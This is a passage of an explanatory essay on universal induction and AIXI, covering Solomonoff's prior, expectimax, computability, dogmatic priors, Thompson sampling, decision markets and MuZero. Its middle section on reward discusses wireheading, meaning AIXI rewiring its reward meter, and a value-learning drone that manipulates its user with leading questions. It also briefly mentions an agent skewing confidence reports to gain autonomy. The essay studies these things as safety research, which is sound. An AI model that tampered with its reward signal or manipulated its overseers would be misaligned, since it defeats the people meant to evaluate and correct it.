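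The mixture also covers random processes. A program can contain a rule such as "rain on 70% of evenings", followed by arbitrary bits that serve as its coin tosses. Together, the programs that share this rule but have different bits make the same predictions as a truly random process that follows it. M is equivalent to a weighted average over every computable probability distribution, where a distribution μ has a weight of about 2^−K(μ).

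This prior avoids a problem with Laplace's even prior, which gives zero probability to any exact chance of rain, and so to the hypothesis that rain *always* follows such an evening. That probability would stay at zero even if rain followed a thousand such evenings in a row. In Solomonoff's mixture, "print 1 forever" is a short program with a positive weight, and after a long enough run of rain, that program has most of the probability. For any finite record, some program prints it, if only by listing it, so M(x) is never zero and the quota farmer's trouble can't arise.

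### How many mistakes the predictor makes

Suppose a program of K bits generates the string. That program contributes 2^−K to M(x) however long x becomes, so M(x) never falls below 2^−K. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor assigned to each successive bit. When the predictor guesses wrong, it has assigned the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, which reduces the product by at least half. This can happen at most K times. If the world is a 100-bit program, the predictor will therefore guess wrong at most 100 times in an endless string.

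Solomonoff proved a more general theorem in 1978, which also covers strings that involve chance. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states it as

Σₜ E[(M(next bit is 0) − μ(next bit is 0))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ)

up to a constant. Here μ is the true distribution, E is the average over the strings that μ may generate, and the sum runs over every time step t from the first onwards. An infinite sum can stay below a fixed number only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities. If K(μ) is 100, the limit is about 35. Errors of 0.1 or more each add at least 0.01 to the sum, so on average there can be at most about 3,500 of them.

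The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Hutter pointed out in 2009 that the predictions remain comparatively uncertain at moments that are easy to describe. The program "print 1 until the millionth bit, then print 0" is short, so it keeps a noticeable weight until the millionth bit arrives.

The theorem also assumes that μ is one of the distributions in the mixture, a condition called a grain of truth. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter says this is not a serious constraint once the mixture includes everything computable, and for most data that seems fair. But data can be partly regular without satisfying the condition. Hutter's example is a string in which every second bit copies the one before, while the other bits follow no computable rule. A person would easily spot the copying, but in 2009 Hutter didn't know whether Solomonoff's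 predictor would. In 2011 he, Tor Lattimore and Vaibhav Gavane proved that it will if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, and that the original version can miss very simple patterns of this kind.

### Adding actions

In cycle k, the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept xₖ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₖ. A hypothesis about the environment is a program that reads actions and prints percepts. It must print each percept before it reads the next action, so an action can't change earlier percepts. A program fits the history if it prints all the past percepts when given the past actions.

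AIXI treats its own actions only as inputs to the programs and doesn't assign them probabilities. The convergence theorem therefore still holds. Whatever actions AIXI takes, its predictions of the percepts that follow converge to the true probabilities. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof.

If the agent's life lasts m cycles, AIXI chooses its action in cycle k by the formula

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

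where each max runs over the actions of one cycle, the sum after it runs over the percepts of that cycle, and the last sum runs over the programs q that print x₁ … xₘ when given a₁ … aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the predictor, which gives each complete history, past and future, the total weight of the programs that would produce it. The square brackets hold the evaluation, which adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating maxima and sums are an expectimax search, like the search for backgammon but with the environment in place of the dice. Each max stands to the right of the sums over earlier percepts because the agent will have seen those percepts when it makes that choice. The "arg max" picks the action that leads to the highest value.

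The last sum includes only programs that reproduce the actual past, so the formula needs no separate step for Bayes's rule. The weights of these programs don't have to add up to one, because dividing every action's value by the same number would not change the choice.

AIXI's formula has no minimising step for an opponent, because an opponent is part of the environment. If AIXI played chess, it would have to learn both the rules and the opponent's habits. Hutter showed that if the probabilities are known and the opponent plays perfectly, the formula reduces to minimax.

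### Three hypotheses and two buttons

Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B, and a successful press gives a reward of 1. For simplicity, suppose the agent considers only three programs.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | 2^−length | Probability at the start | After one unpaid press of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B pays | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Neither pays | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

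With a single press, A has an expected reward of 1/2 and B has 1/4. If the agent presses A and gets nothing, that result rules out the first program. The other two programs have equal weights, so the expected reward of B rises to 1/2.

With two presses, the agent has to take this change into account before it makes the first one. If A pays, it will press A again. If not, it will try B:

A first: 1/2 × (1 + 1) + 1/2 × (0 + 1/2) = 1.25

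B first: 1/4 × (1 + 1) + 3/4 × (0 + 2/3) = 1

The 2/3 is the probability that A pays once B has failed. Using the raw weights from the third column gives 0.625 and 0.5 instead, which leads to the same choice.

If a third button is certain to give a reward of 0.6, the agent should press it when only one press is left. With two presses, taking the safe reward twice is worth 1.2, while trying A first is worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 1.3. So the agent gives up some immediate reward to find out whether A gives a reward. This requires no separate rule for exploring, because expectimax already counts what the agent could do with the information.

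### Reward, and agents that learn what to value

AIXI's design doesn't specify which outcomes are good. Rewards arrive as part of the percept, so AIXI has to predict them along with everything else. Hutter presented this as a convenience, since a designer who doesn't know the utility function can leave it to the environment with the other unknowns. But it also means that AIXI doesn't cleanly separate prediction from evaluation, because the predictor has to learn which outcomes are good and evaluation only adds up the predicted rewards.

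It also means that the agent values the signal rather than whatever the signal was supposed to measure. The forum post *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* describes how AIXI, given the chance, would tamper with its input channel so that it observed only good things, which researchers call wireheading. If AIXI has learned that pressing A gives a reward of 1 and that rewiring the reward meter gives a reward of 10 every cycle, rewiring scores higher under its formula.

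Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed removing the reward signal. In the simpler version, the designer gives the agent a utility function U over complete histories h, and the agent picks the action with the highest

Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

Because a history includes the agent's own actions, U can give a low score to a history in which the agent rewired the meter and then saw high readings. The predictor is unchanged, and the evaluation is still separate from it.

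Writing down such a function for anything people care about is very hard, which is why Dewey also described value learners. These agents have a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, given the history. They maximise

Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

where the second sum runs over the functions in the pool. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver your sandwich to your home or your workplace. Suppose it thinks, with probability 0.7, that you want it at work, and that the right place is worth 1 and the wrong place 0. Flying straight to your workplace is worth 0.7. If checking your calendar would settle the matter and costs 0.1, checking first is worth 0.9. The drone looks for evidence about what is valuable in the same way that the farmer looked for evidence about rain.

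This adds a second kind of induction, and its prior is harder to justify. Nothing in a history directly shows which utility function is correct, so the designer has to decide what counts as evidence. A poor decision can bring wireheading back. Suppose the drone treats any message from you as proof of what you want, and can get you to reply "work is fine" by asking a leading question. After that reply, P(U | h) is close to 1 for the function the drone finds easy to satisfy, so the formula favours asking the question. To prevent this, the rule for P(U | h) must ensure that no action shifts the probabilities in a predictable direction. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues later called rules that fail this test "riggable".

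At the level of hardware, AIXI and Dewey's value learner are both machines that raise a number they calculate, and some critics replied that any working value learner is therefore a reward maximiser. But the two agents prefer different plans, because AIXI scores a plan to rewire its meter by the readings it would get afterwards, while Dewey's agent scores the same plan with the function it has now.

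Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing partway through, so the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than one. The agent's evaluation of its actions then depends on how it treats the missing probability. In Hutter's formula the missing probability adds nothing to expected reward, which works like a chance of dying because he assumes that rewards are never negative. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to any utility function in which the distant future matters less and less, and proves that an optimal policy exists. It also considers treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, which roughly means valuing it as the worst outcome still possible.

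*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) instead bases the agent's evaluation of outcomes entirely on its predictor. The agent tries to explore its world as fully as possible and needs no teacher to reward it. In the button example, it would press A first, because either result rules out hypotheses that hold half of the probability. If A gave a reward, AIXI would keep pressing it, but Orseau's agent would have nothing left to learn from pressing A.

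### An agent outside its world

Hutter's 2003 paper models the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other can't read or change. AIXI is therefore a dualistic agent, meaning that the environment determines what it observes and what rewards it receives but can't interfere with its reasoning.

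Suppose pressing a button gives an immediate reward of 3 but damages the agent so that it chooses badly from then on. AIXI could learn that the button gives a reward of 3. But its formula still takes the maximum over actions at every later step, so AIXI evaluates the button as if it would keep choosing well after the damage. This kind of accident can happen to a program on a computer or to anything with a brain.

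AIXI's mixture contains only computable worlds, but AIXI itself is not computable. Its hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains AIXI's own reasoning or a second AIXI. In those cases the mixture lacks a grain of truth, meaning a hypothesis that matches the true world. In later designs such as Self-AIXI and joint AIXI, the agent also predicts its own actions.

### Why no computer can run it

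To calculate M(x), a computer could run every program side by side and add a program's weight as soon as it had printed x. Some programs run for a very long time without printing anything, and Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem implies that no general method can determine which of them will eventually print x. The total therefore rises towards M(x), but the computer cannot calculate how much is still missing.

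AIXI uses ratios of such totals, and an estimate of a ratio can go down as well as up. Hutter calls AIXI's actions limit-computable. A program could keep revising its choice of action and would eventually settle on one, except in exact ties, but it couldn't detect when it had settled.

No computable predictor can learn every computable string. Given any computable predictor, a programmer can write a program that runs it and always prints the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor gets every bit of the resulting string wrong, whereas Solomonoff's predictor would learn the string after finitely many mistakes.

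The search would be impractical even if predictions required no computation, because the formula covers every possible future. With four actions and sixteen possible percepts, there are 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, ways for the next ten cycles to go. Hutter assumes that rewards have a maximum, so Ballard's method could prune some of these branches without changing the chosen action, but far too few to make the search practical.

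Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl. It considers every action-choosing program up to l bits long and gives each one t steps per cycle. Each program must have a proof that it never overestimates its future reward, and AIXItl follows the one with the highest estimate. The running time is of the order t × 2ˡ, which for programs of only 100 bits is about 10³⁰ times as long as running one of them.

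### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced both halves of the formula with methods that an ordinary computer could run. The resulting agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, is named after those methods, Monte Carlo search and context-tree weighting. A shorter version of the work, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), presented the agent as the first practical one built from the theory.

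Context-tree weighting is a prediction method that information theorists developed in the 1990s. Its hypotheses are trees of questions about the most recent bits. One tree might use a first counter if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, the bit before that determines whether the tree uses a second counter or a third. A counter that has recorded a zeros and b ones gives the next bit a probability of (b + ½)/(a + b + 1) of being 1. This formula is similar to Laplace's rule, and for seven rainy evenings out of ten it gives 0.68 instead of 0.67.

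Each tree has a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the number of bits needed to describe its shape. If trees may have up to three levels, the example takes five bits and has a weight of 1/32. This applies Solomonoff's preference for simplicity to a smaller set of hypotheses. There are 458,330 trees with up to five levels, and the method averages over all of them exactly, while the work per bit grows only in proportion to the depth. Like AIXI, the agent adds its actions to the record without trying to predict them.

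For the search, the program samples possible futures. It picks actions, draws percepts from the predictor until it reaches a fixed horizon, adds up the rewards, and uses the total to update its estimates along the way. To decide which action to try next, it takes the action's average reward so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and adds a bonus:

average + C × √(log T / Tₐ)

where T is the number of samples that have passed through the position, Tₐ is the number that chose this action, and C sets the size of the bonus. If C is 1, an action that averaged 0.6 over 80 samples scores 0.84, and one that averaged 0.5 over 20 samples scores 0.98, so the second gets the next sample. With unlimited samples the estimates converge to the expectimax values. With a limited number, the search leaves most of the tree unexamined, so its pruning is lossy.

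During the search, the program updates the predictor's context trees on every imagined percept and reverses the updates at the end of each sample. The updates give the search the probabilities that the predictor would assign if the agent had received those percepts. In the button example, an unrewarded press of A changes the probability that B gives a reward, and a search that ignored the change would undervalue trying A.

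Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems: three small mazes and grids, two versions of a puzzle about a tiger, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, a three-card form of poker, and Pacman with limited vision. The agent started each problem without knowing the rules or what the bits in its percepts meant.

In the tiger problem, one door hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and the right answer 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. After the agent listens once, opening the door that the answer favors has an expected reward of −6.5. If the agent listens twice and hears the same answer, that answer is right with probability 0.97, and the expected reward of opening the door rises to 6.7. To do well, the agent has to learn these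 rewards and probabilities from its own experience.

The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. In the random rounds, every move has the same average payoff, but scissors gives the opponent a chance to win with rock, and then paper is sure to win the next round. The agent therefore has to value a move for the mistake it may lead the opponent to make. Playing this way earns an average of 0.25 per round. In the poker game, the agent could average at most 1/18 of a chip per round against its opponent.

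MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where the researchers compared them. The researchers used Pacman to test how far the method would scale, and nobody knows the best possible score for it. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

These results were encouraging in 2009, but the problems are tiny by present standards and the agent differs from AIXI in important ways. In Pacman, each cycle takes up 26 bits and the predictor could use only the last 96, which is fewer than four moves of a game played in a 17-by-17 maze. The real game is therefore not among its hypotheses. The agent's search looked only four moves ahead in Pacman and at most twelve in any of the problems. The benefits of exploring often come later than that, so the researchers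 made the agent take random actions while it was learning, which AIXI does not need to do.

Later work has tried to widen the class of hypotheses. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs so that the networks would learn to predict as Solomonoff's mixture does. Samuel Yang-Zhao, Kee Siong Ng and Hutter described DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that can accept new models from a human operator while it runs. This is a practical way to help an agent that lacks a grain of truth, meaning that its hypotheses don't include the true environment, provided that the human has a better model to offer.

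### Is AIXI the most intelligent unbiased agent?

In the original paper, Hutter claimed to give strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats the claim, using a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter. They score an agent by its expected reward in every computable environment, weighting each environment μ by 2^−K(μ). AIXI maximises expected reward under essentially the same weights, so it comes first by definition, just as the dry-valley farmer would in a ranking of farmers that used her prior.

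The claim therefore depends on whether these weights are special, and they vary with the universal machine. Sunehag and Hutter (2011) illustrate this in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit of the code separates fruit from vegetables and a second bit separates the fruits, the carrot has a probability of 1/2, but if each item has its own symbol, the probability is 1/3. Both codes treat their symbols equally, so an agent can be unbiased only relative to a code. Likewise, on a machine where "B pays" took two bits and "A pays" took three, the agent with the buttons would start with B.

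The usual defence of an arbitrary choice of universal machine is that any such machine can imitate any other. If the imitation takes a program of c bits, switching machines changes K by at most about c. This defence works well for prediction because, in a deterministic world, the wrong machine leads to at most about c extra mistakes, which become negligible as data accumulates without limit.

It is much weaker for an agent that acts. Hutter gave an example in which the first action leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, or to hell, with a reward of 0. There are two possible worlds, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. The choice of machine determines which world has the shorter program, and even if the difference is a single bit, AIXI takes the action that is right for that world. If AIXI is in the other world, it cannot correct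 the mistake.

In another of Hutter's examples, only one action out of a large number ever yields reward. If that action has a 20-bit code, a predictor that watched someone else use it would make at most about 20 mistakes before learning it. An agent that has to find the code for itself may fail more than a million times. This is true of any agent, not just AIXI, but it shows that fast convergence of predictions doesn't guarantee fast convergence to good behaviour.

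Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include every computable one. If two policies behave differently at some point, some computable environment rewards the first one's behaviour there and punishes the second's, so the second can't do at least as well in every environment.

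A universal machine that was clearly more natural than the others would answer most of the objection. In 2009, Hutter called finding one the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. Markus Müller had already tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, because he expected unnatural machines to be hard to imitate. He proved that the process never settles on a ranking, and argued that other attempts would fail for a similar reason.

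So the claim is true only in the sense that each farmer was right given a prior. Hutter allows for this reading and compares AIXI to Laplace's rule, which is also optimal if one accepts a uniform prior. But the farmers see the weather whatever they do, so the evidence can correct a bad prior, while AIXI's evidence can depend on its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some universal priors keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, because they lead it to avoid the actions that would prove them wrong.

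## Learning only from the actions one takes

An agent that chooses between two actions sees only the consequences of the one it takes. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out the next day whether it rained, whatever she predicted. Hutter calls a setting passive if the action doesn't influence the environment, as when someone chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses. In an active setting, such as medicine or chess, a single mistake can kill the patient or lose the game.

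Solomonoff's limit on prediction errors applies to the passive setting. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) reported that a comparable guarantee, that AIXI quickly learns to behave optimally, is impossible in some active settings and unproven in others. The example of a machine with two levers shows why.

### Two levers

An agent chooses between two levers each round. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent has never pulled the second, and it assigns probability 0.3 to that lever always giving 1 and probability 0.7 to it always giving 0. A single pull would show which is true.

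If N rounds are left and the agent tries the second lever, it has a 0.3 chance of earning 1 in every round. Otherwise it earns nothing once and goes back to the first lever for the other N − 1 rounds. Trying is therefore worth

0.3 × N + 0.7 × 0.5 × (N − 1) = 0.65N − 0.35

and staying with the first lever is worth 0.5N. With two rounds left, trying is worth 0.95 and staying is worth 1. With three rounds left, trying is worth 1.6 and staying 1.5, so from N = 3 the agent should try.

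Suppose the agent also assigns probability h to the possibility that touching the second lever breaks the machine, which then pays zero forever. If the machine doesn't break, the earlier probabilities apply, so the value of trying the second lever is (1 − h)(0.65N − 0.35).

| h | Value of trying once | Rounds needed before trying is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65N − 0.35 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.585N − 0.315 | 4 |
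| 0.2 | 0.52N − 0.28 | 15 |
| 3/13 (about 0.23) | 0.5N − 0.27 | never |
| 0.3 | 0.455N − 0.245 | never |

If h is 3/13 or more, the agent never tries the second lever, however many rounds remain. Pulling the first lever doesn't change its beliefs, because every hypothesis it holds assigns probability 1 to that lever paying 0.5. Bayes's rule therefore leaves h the same even after a million rounds. If the second lever really pays 1, the agent earns half of what it could have, despite never making a wrong prediction.

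### Correct predictions on the path, wrong ones off it

The lever agent perfectly predicts what follows the actions it takes (its on-path predictions), but may be badly wrong about what would follow other actions (its off-path predictions). The convergence theorem for AIXI covers only on-path predictions. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but generally not those of actions it avoids.

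Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far this can go. They scaled rewards so that the value of any policy lies between 0 and 1. Then they picked an arbitrary computable policy π, which may be a terrible one, and a small number ε. From AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ they built an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, ν pays zero and goes on paying zero for ever. The new mixture is

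ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so the agent's belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and its belief in ξ stays at ε/(1 + ε). Departing from π yields no reward if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε). An agent with this prior therefore keeps following π as long as it expects a reward of more than ε from doing so. If ε is 0.01, the expected reward from departing is at most 0.0099, and the agent will stay with a policy that yields 2% of the maximum reward.

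Leike and Hutter called this a *dogmatic prior*, because the threat of hell makes the agent do whatever π prescribes. With such a prior, AIXI can get stuck on any lever that gives a reward above zero. If its task is to predict bits and π gets every third bit right, AIXI will get a third of them right, fewer than random guessing would on average.

A grain of truth doesn't prevent this, because ξ′ still gives positive weight to every computable environment. A dogmatic prior would do little harm to a passive predictor. If ε is 0.01, the machine behind the prior needs only seven extra bits to run the original programs, so the predictor makes at most about seven extra mistakes.

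The problem isn't limited to AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adapts the proof to hypothesis classes that don't contain the mixture. The adapted proof pairs each environment with a second one that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy π but penalizes any departure from it, and gives the second environment much more weight.

Leike and Hutter also construct an agent with a lifetime of m cycles for which every policy is optimal. Every program on their altered machine starts with a string of m bits, which flips some of the agent's first m actions before the environment receives them. All strings of that length are equally likely, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

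These priors are contrived. The second one needs a machine with no programs shorter than the agent's life, and it stops working if the agent lives longer. Leike and Hutter say that such machines should count as unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, and requiring a short translation to and from a reference machine only raises the same question about that machine. The lever agent's prior is also less extreme, since it needs only a 25% suspicion that an unfamiliar lever is dangerous, and many sensible people have held beliefs like that.

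### What happens to the optimality claims

AIXI comes first in Legg and Hutter's ranking of agents when the ranking uses AIXI's own prior. According to Leike and Hutter, a version of AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original ranking. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, is very nearly the best in a ranking based on some universal prior. Every policy is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior.

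A weaker requirement is that the agent eventually behave well. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if the gap between its expected future reward and the best still available shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments. An agent that discounts the future, meaning that it gives later rewards less weight, has to start collecting rewards before it has explored much. It relies on its prior when it knows least, and then explores too little to correct the prior's biases.

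However, the Bayes-optimal policy does converge to the best policy for its environment if the agent can always return to any situation, whatever it has done, the range of states is simple enough to learn, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages.

### Exploring on purpose

The obvious repair is to make the agent try things that its own calculation advises against. MC-AIXI-CTW did this crudely, with random actions. A more systematic method is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied it for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The agent repeats three steps:

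1. Draw one hypothesis at random, using the current posterior probabilities.
2. Follow the policy that would be best if this hypothesis were certainly true, for one effective horizon.
3. Update the probabilities on everything it has seen, and draw again.

The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain nearly all the weight the agent gives to the future. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the next 459 steps contain 99% of the weight.

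The lever agent with h = 0.5 would never try the second lever if it maximised expected utility. It assigns probability 0.5 to that lever breaking the machine, 0.15 to its paying 1 and 0.35 to its paying nothing. Under Thompson sampling, each draw has a 15% chance of selecting the hypothesis that the lever pays 1, in which case the agent pulls it. Pulling the first lever doesn't change these probabilities, so the chance stays at 15% until the agent tries the second. The probability that it does so within ten draws is 0.8.

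Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning the expected gap shrinks to zero. Roughly, this is because the agent keeps following policies that are best under its surviving hypotheses. Its on-path evidence therefore covers those policies too, and hypotheses that are wrong about them lose weight. In the long run, the best policy for whichever hypothesis the agent draws is nearly the best for the real environment.

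The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. The agent's mistakes become rarer but never stop entirely. In one of the paper's examples, a path to a higher reward may open at some unknown time or stay closed forever. However often the agent has found it closed, it may still open later, so the agent has to keep checking, and it gives up some reward each time.

Thompson sampling doesn't make all predictions about untaken actions accurate, because it explores only what would be best under some hypothesis. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, has phases in which it picks the actions with the highest expected information gain, and it eventually learns to predict the results of policies it doesn't follow. Its losses, averaged over time, go to zero. But to achieve this, it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lead to extreme losses or danger.

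In 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still recommended adding an exploration component, such as Thompson sampling. This is a convincing remedy for bad priors, but it has a drawback.

### What exploring costs

With h = 0.5 and a thousand rounds left, the lever agent expects to earn about 325 if it tries the lever once and 500 if it doesn't. When Thompson sampling selects the lever, the agent therefore gives up about 175 in expected earnings. If the lever does break the machine, the agent earns nothing from then on.

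An agent can still be asymptotically optimal after the machine breaks. The definition compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation, and once every action gives zero reward, every action is optimal. Leike and colleagues make this point and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because a trap might contain hidden treasure.

A stricter measure is *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. Thompson sampling's regret per step goes to zero if the discounting meets certain conditions and the environment is recoverable. An environment is recoverable if an agent that has acted as badly as possible can switch to the best policy and regain nearly all of the lost value, with the remaining loss shrinking over time. Without an assumption of this kind, no agent can guarantee that its regret per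 step will go to zero in general. In the choice between heaven and hell, for example, a wrong first action makes regret grow by the same amount every round.

Even when nothing is irreversible, exploring can lose more reward than it gains. Suppose an agent has 101 levers and a hundred rounds to play. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the others gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent doesn't know which. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever every time and gets 1 less in total than if it had known the best lever. Under every hypothesis that a Thompson sampler can draw, one of the other levers is best, so it tries about fifty of them before it finds the right one, and loses about 50.

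If the mixture ξ is itself one of the hypotheses, a designer can make such episodes rarer by giving it a prior probability close to 1. Evidence never changes that probability, so the agent behaves like AIXI most of the time and only occasionally follows another hypothesis. This lowers the expected loss from exploring, but a single pull of a fatal lever still kills the agent. The agent therefore can't learn from its own trials which levers it should never pull, and has to get that knowledge from its prior or from watching somebody else.

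### Forecasts that decide the action

An agent that buys forecasts from experts has the same gap in its evidence. A *scoring rule* pays an expert according to her forecast and what then happens. For a yes-or-no event, one such rule pays 2p − p² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't, where p is the probability she announced. If she believes the probability is q, her expected payment is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if an expert maximizes her expected payment only by reporting what she believes.

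Robin Hanson proposed using such rules to make decisions. In his decision market, experts forecast the results of every available action, the decision-maker takes the action with the best predicted results, and the market cancels the forecasts about the other actions. Each expert receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced, so she earns money by improving on the earlier forecast.

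In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a project manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market puts the chance at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports them, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because B's forecast was already right. If she pushes B's figure down to 65%, the manager hires A, the worse developer. She is then rewarded for improving A's forecast, and the market cancels all forecasts about B, including her false one.

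Under the scoring rule above, the expert's expected payments are as follows.

| How the manager hires and pays | Honest forecast | B lowered to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the favourite | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hires the favourite 90% of the time | 0.001 | 0.00675 |
| The same, with each score divided by the probability of that hire | 0.01 | −0.0125 |

Randomising alone isn't enough, because the lie still makes the manager more likely to hire the developer the expert can earn from. Dividing the payment by the probability of the hire removes this advantage. If the manager hires A with probability 0.1, the expert's payment for A is ten times as large but arrives a tenth as often. Her expected payment is therefore the same as in two separate prediction markets that both pay out, and lying about B lowers it by 0.0225.

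Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule makes honesty strictly best for experts in a decision market that always picks the favourite. Chen and colleagues extended the result to every decision rule that gives some action a probability of zero. Their proof considers two experts who disagree only about that action. Nobody will see its result, so both experts would expect the same payment from any given forecast. If one expert's honest forecast has an expected payment at least as high as the other's, the second expert can do at least as well by copying the first. Honesty therefore can't be strictly best for both. If every action has a positive probability, dividing the score by the probability of the chosen action always makes honesty strictly best.

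The manager would like to make the worse hire very unlikely, but lowering its probability raises the amount she may have to pay if she makes it. Say a score of 1 is worth $1,000 and both markets open at 50%. Before the scores are divided by the probability of the hire, she can owe at most $250. If she hires the less promising developer with probability 0.05, she may owe $5,000 when she does, and at 0.01 she may owe $25,000. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest starting from her budget, giving each action the smallest probability the budget allows, and adding the remaining probability to her preferred action.

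The paper acknowledges a practical weakness. After paying to learn that B is the better developer, the manager must sometimes hire A anyway, and experts may not believe that she will. The paper calls this "simply not credible behavior". It seems a serious obstacle wherever the stakes are high, since a hospital could hardly promise to give one patient in twenty the treatment its forecasters advised against.

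The manager's problem is easier with a single expert whose payment doesn't depend on anyone else's forecast. Under the same rule, she expects to earn 0.8² = 0.64 if the manager hires B and 0.7² = 0.49 if the manager hires A, so she wants the manager to hire the better candidate. The manager gets a good decision without randomising, but can't trust the forecast about A, because the expert could give A any figure below 80% and earn the same.

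*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that this limit is quite general. It proves that when the forecast determines the action, a proper rule's score can depend on the forecasts about rejected actions only through the choice they lead to, so the rule can never strictly reward their accuracy. The simplest rule that gives the forecaster a reason to bring about the best choice scores her by the decision-maker's own utility. On its own, that rule gives her no reason to be accurate about anything except which choice is best.

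Tests of decision-makers also lack the results of the options not taken. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) considers scores based on two agents' choices and the result of the one option the decision-maker took. If there are two options and one agent moves first, no such score can make the distinction the test requires.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) examines a related case, in which an agent reports its confidence and the report affects whether it gets approval to act on its own. Every report is scored, so no results are missing. The reports are distorted because the agent has a stake in the approval, and randomising over actions is not designed to remove that stake.

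According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), making real decisions with such markets still appears to be hard, partly because the contracts involve dividing by small probabilities, which leads to variable payouts or large deposits. Wang and Pfeiffer worked on a version with tradable securities in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021). They later used decision markets in a learning system, which they simulated in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022). Several agents with different information forecast the results of each action and learned to forecast better from strictly proper decision scores. The agents solved a version of the lever problem in which the payoffs depend on a situation that they observe first. In such a system, the random choices that give agents a reason to forecast honestly also provide the exploration.

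## MuZero: a learned model that predicts only what the search needs

AIXI predicts every bit of its percepts, including the many that don't affect its reward. In a video game, it would have to predict the clouds as well as the missiles. MuZero, a DeepMind program, predicts only what its search uses: rewards, the values of positions, and the moves worth considering. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero learned three board games and 57 Atari video games without knowing the rules of any of them.

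### Three learned functions

MuZero's model consists of three functions, which DeepMind trained together as neural networks:

- The *representation function* h turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state, s⁰.
- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
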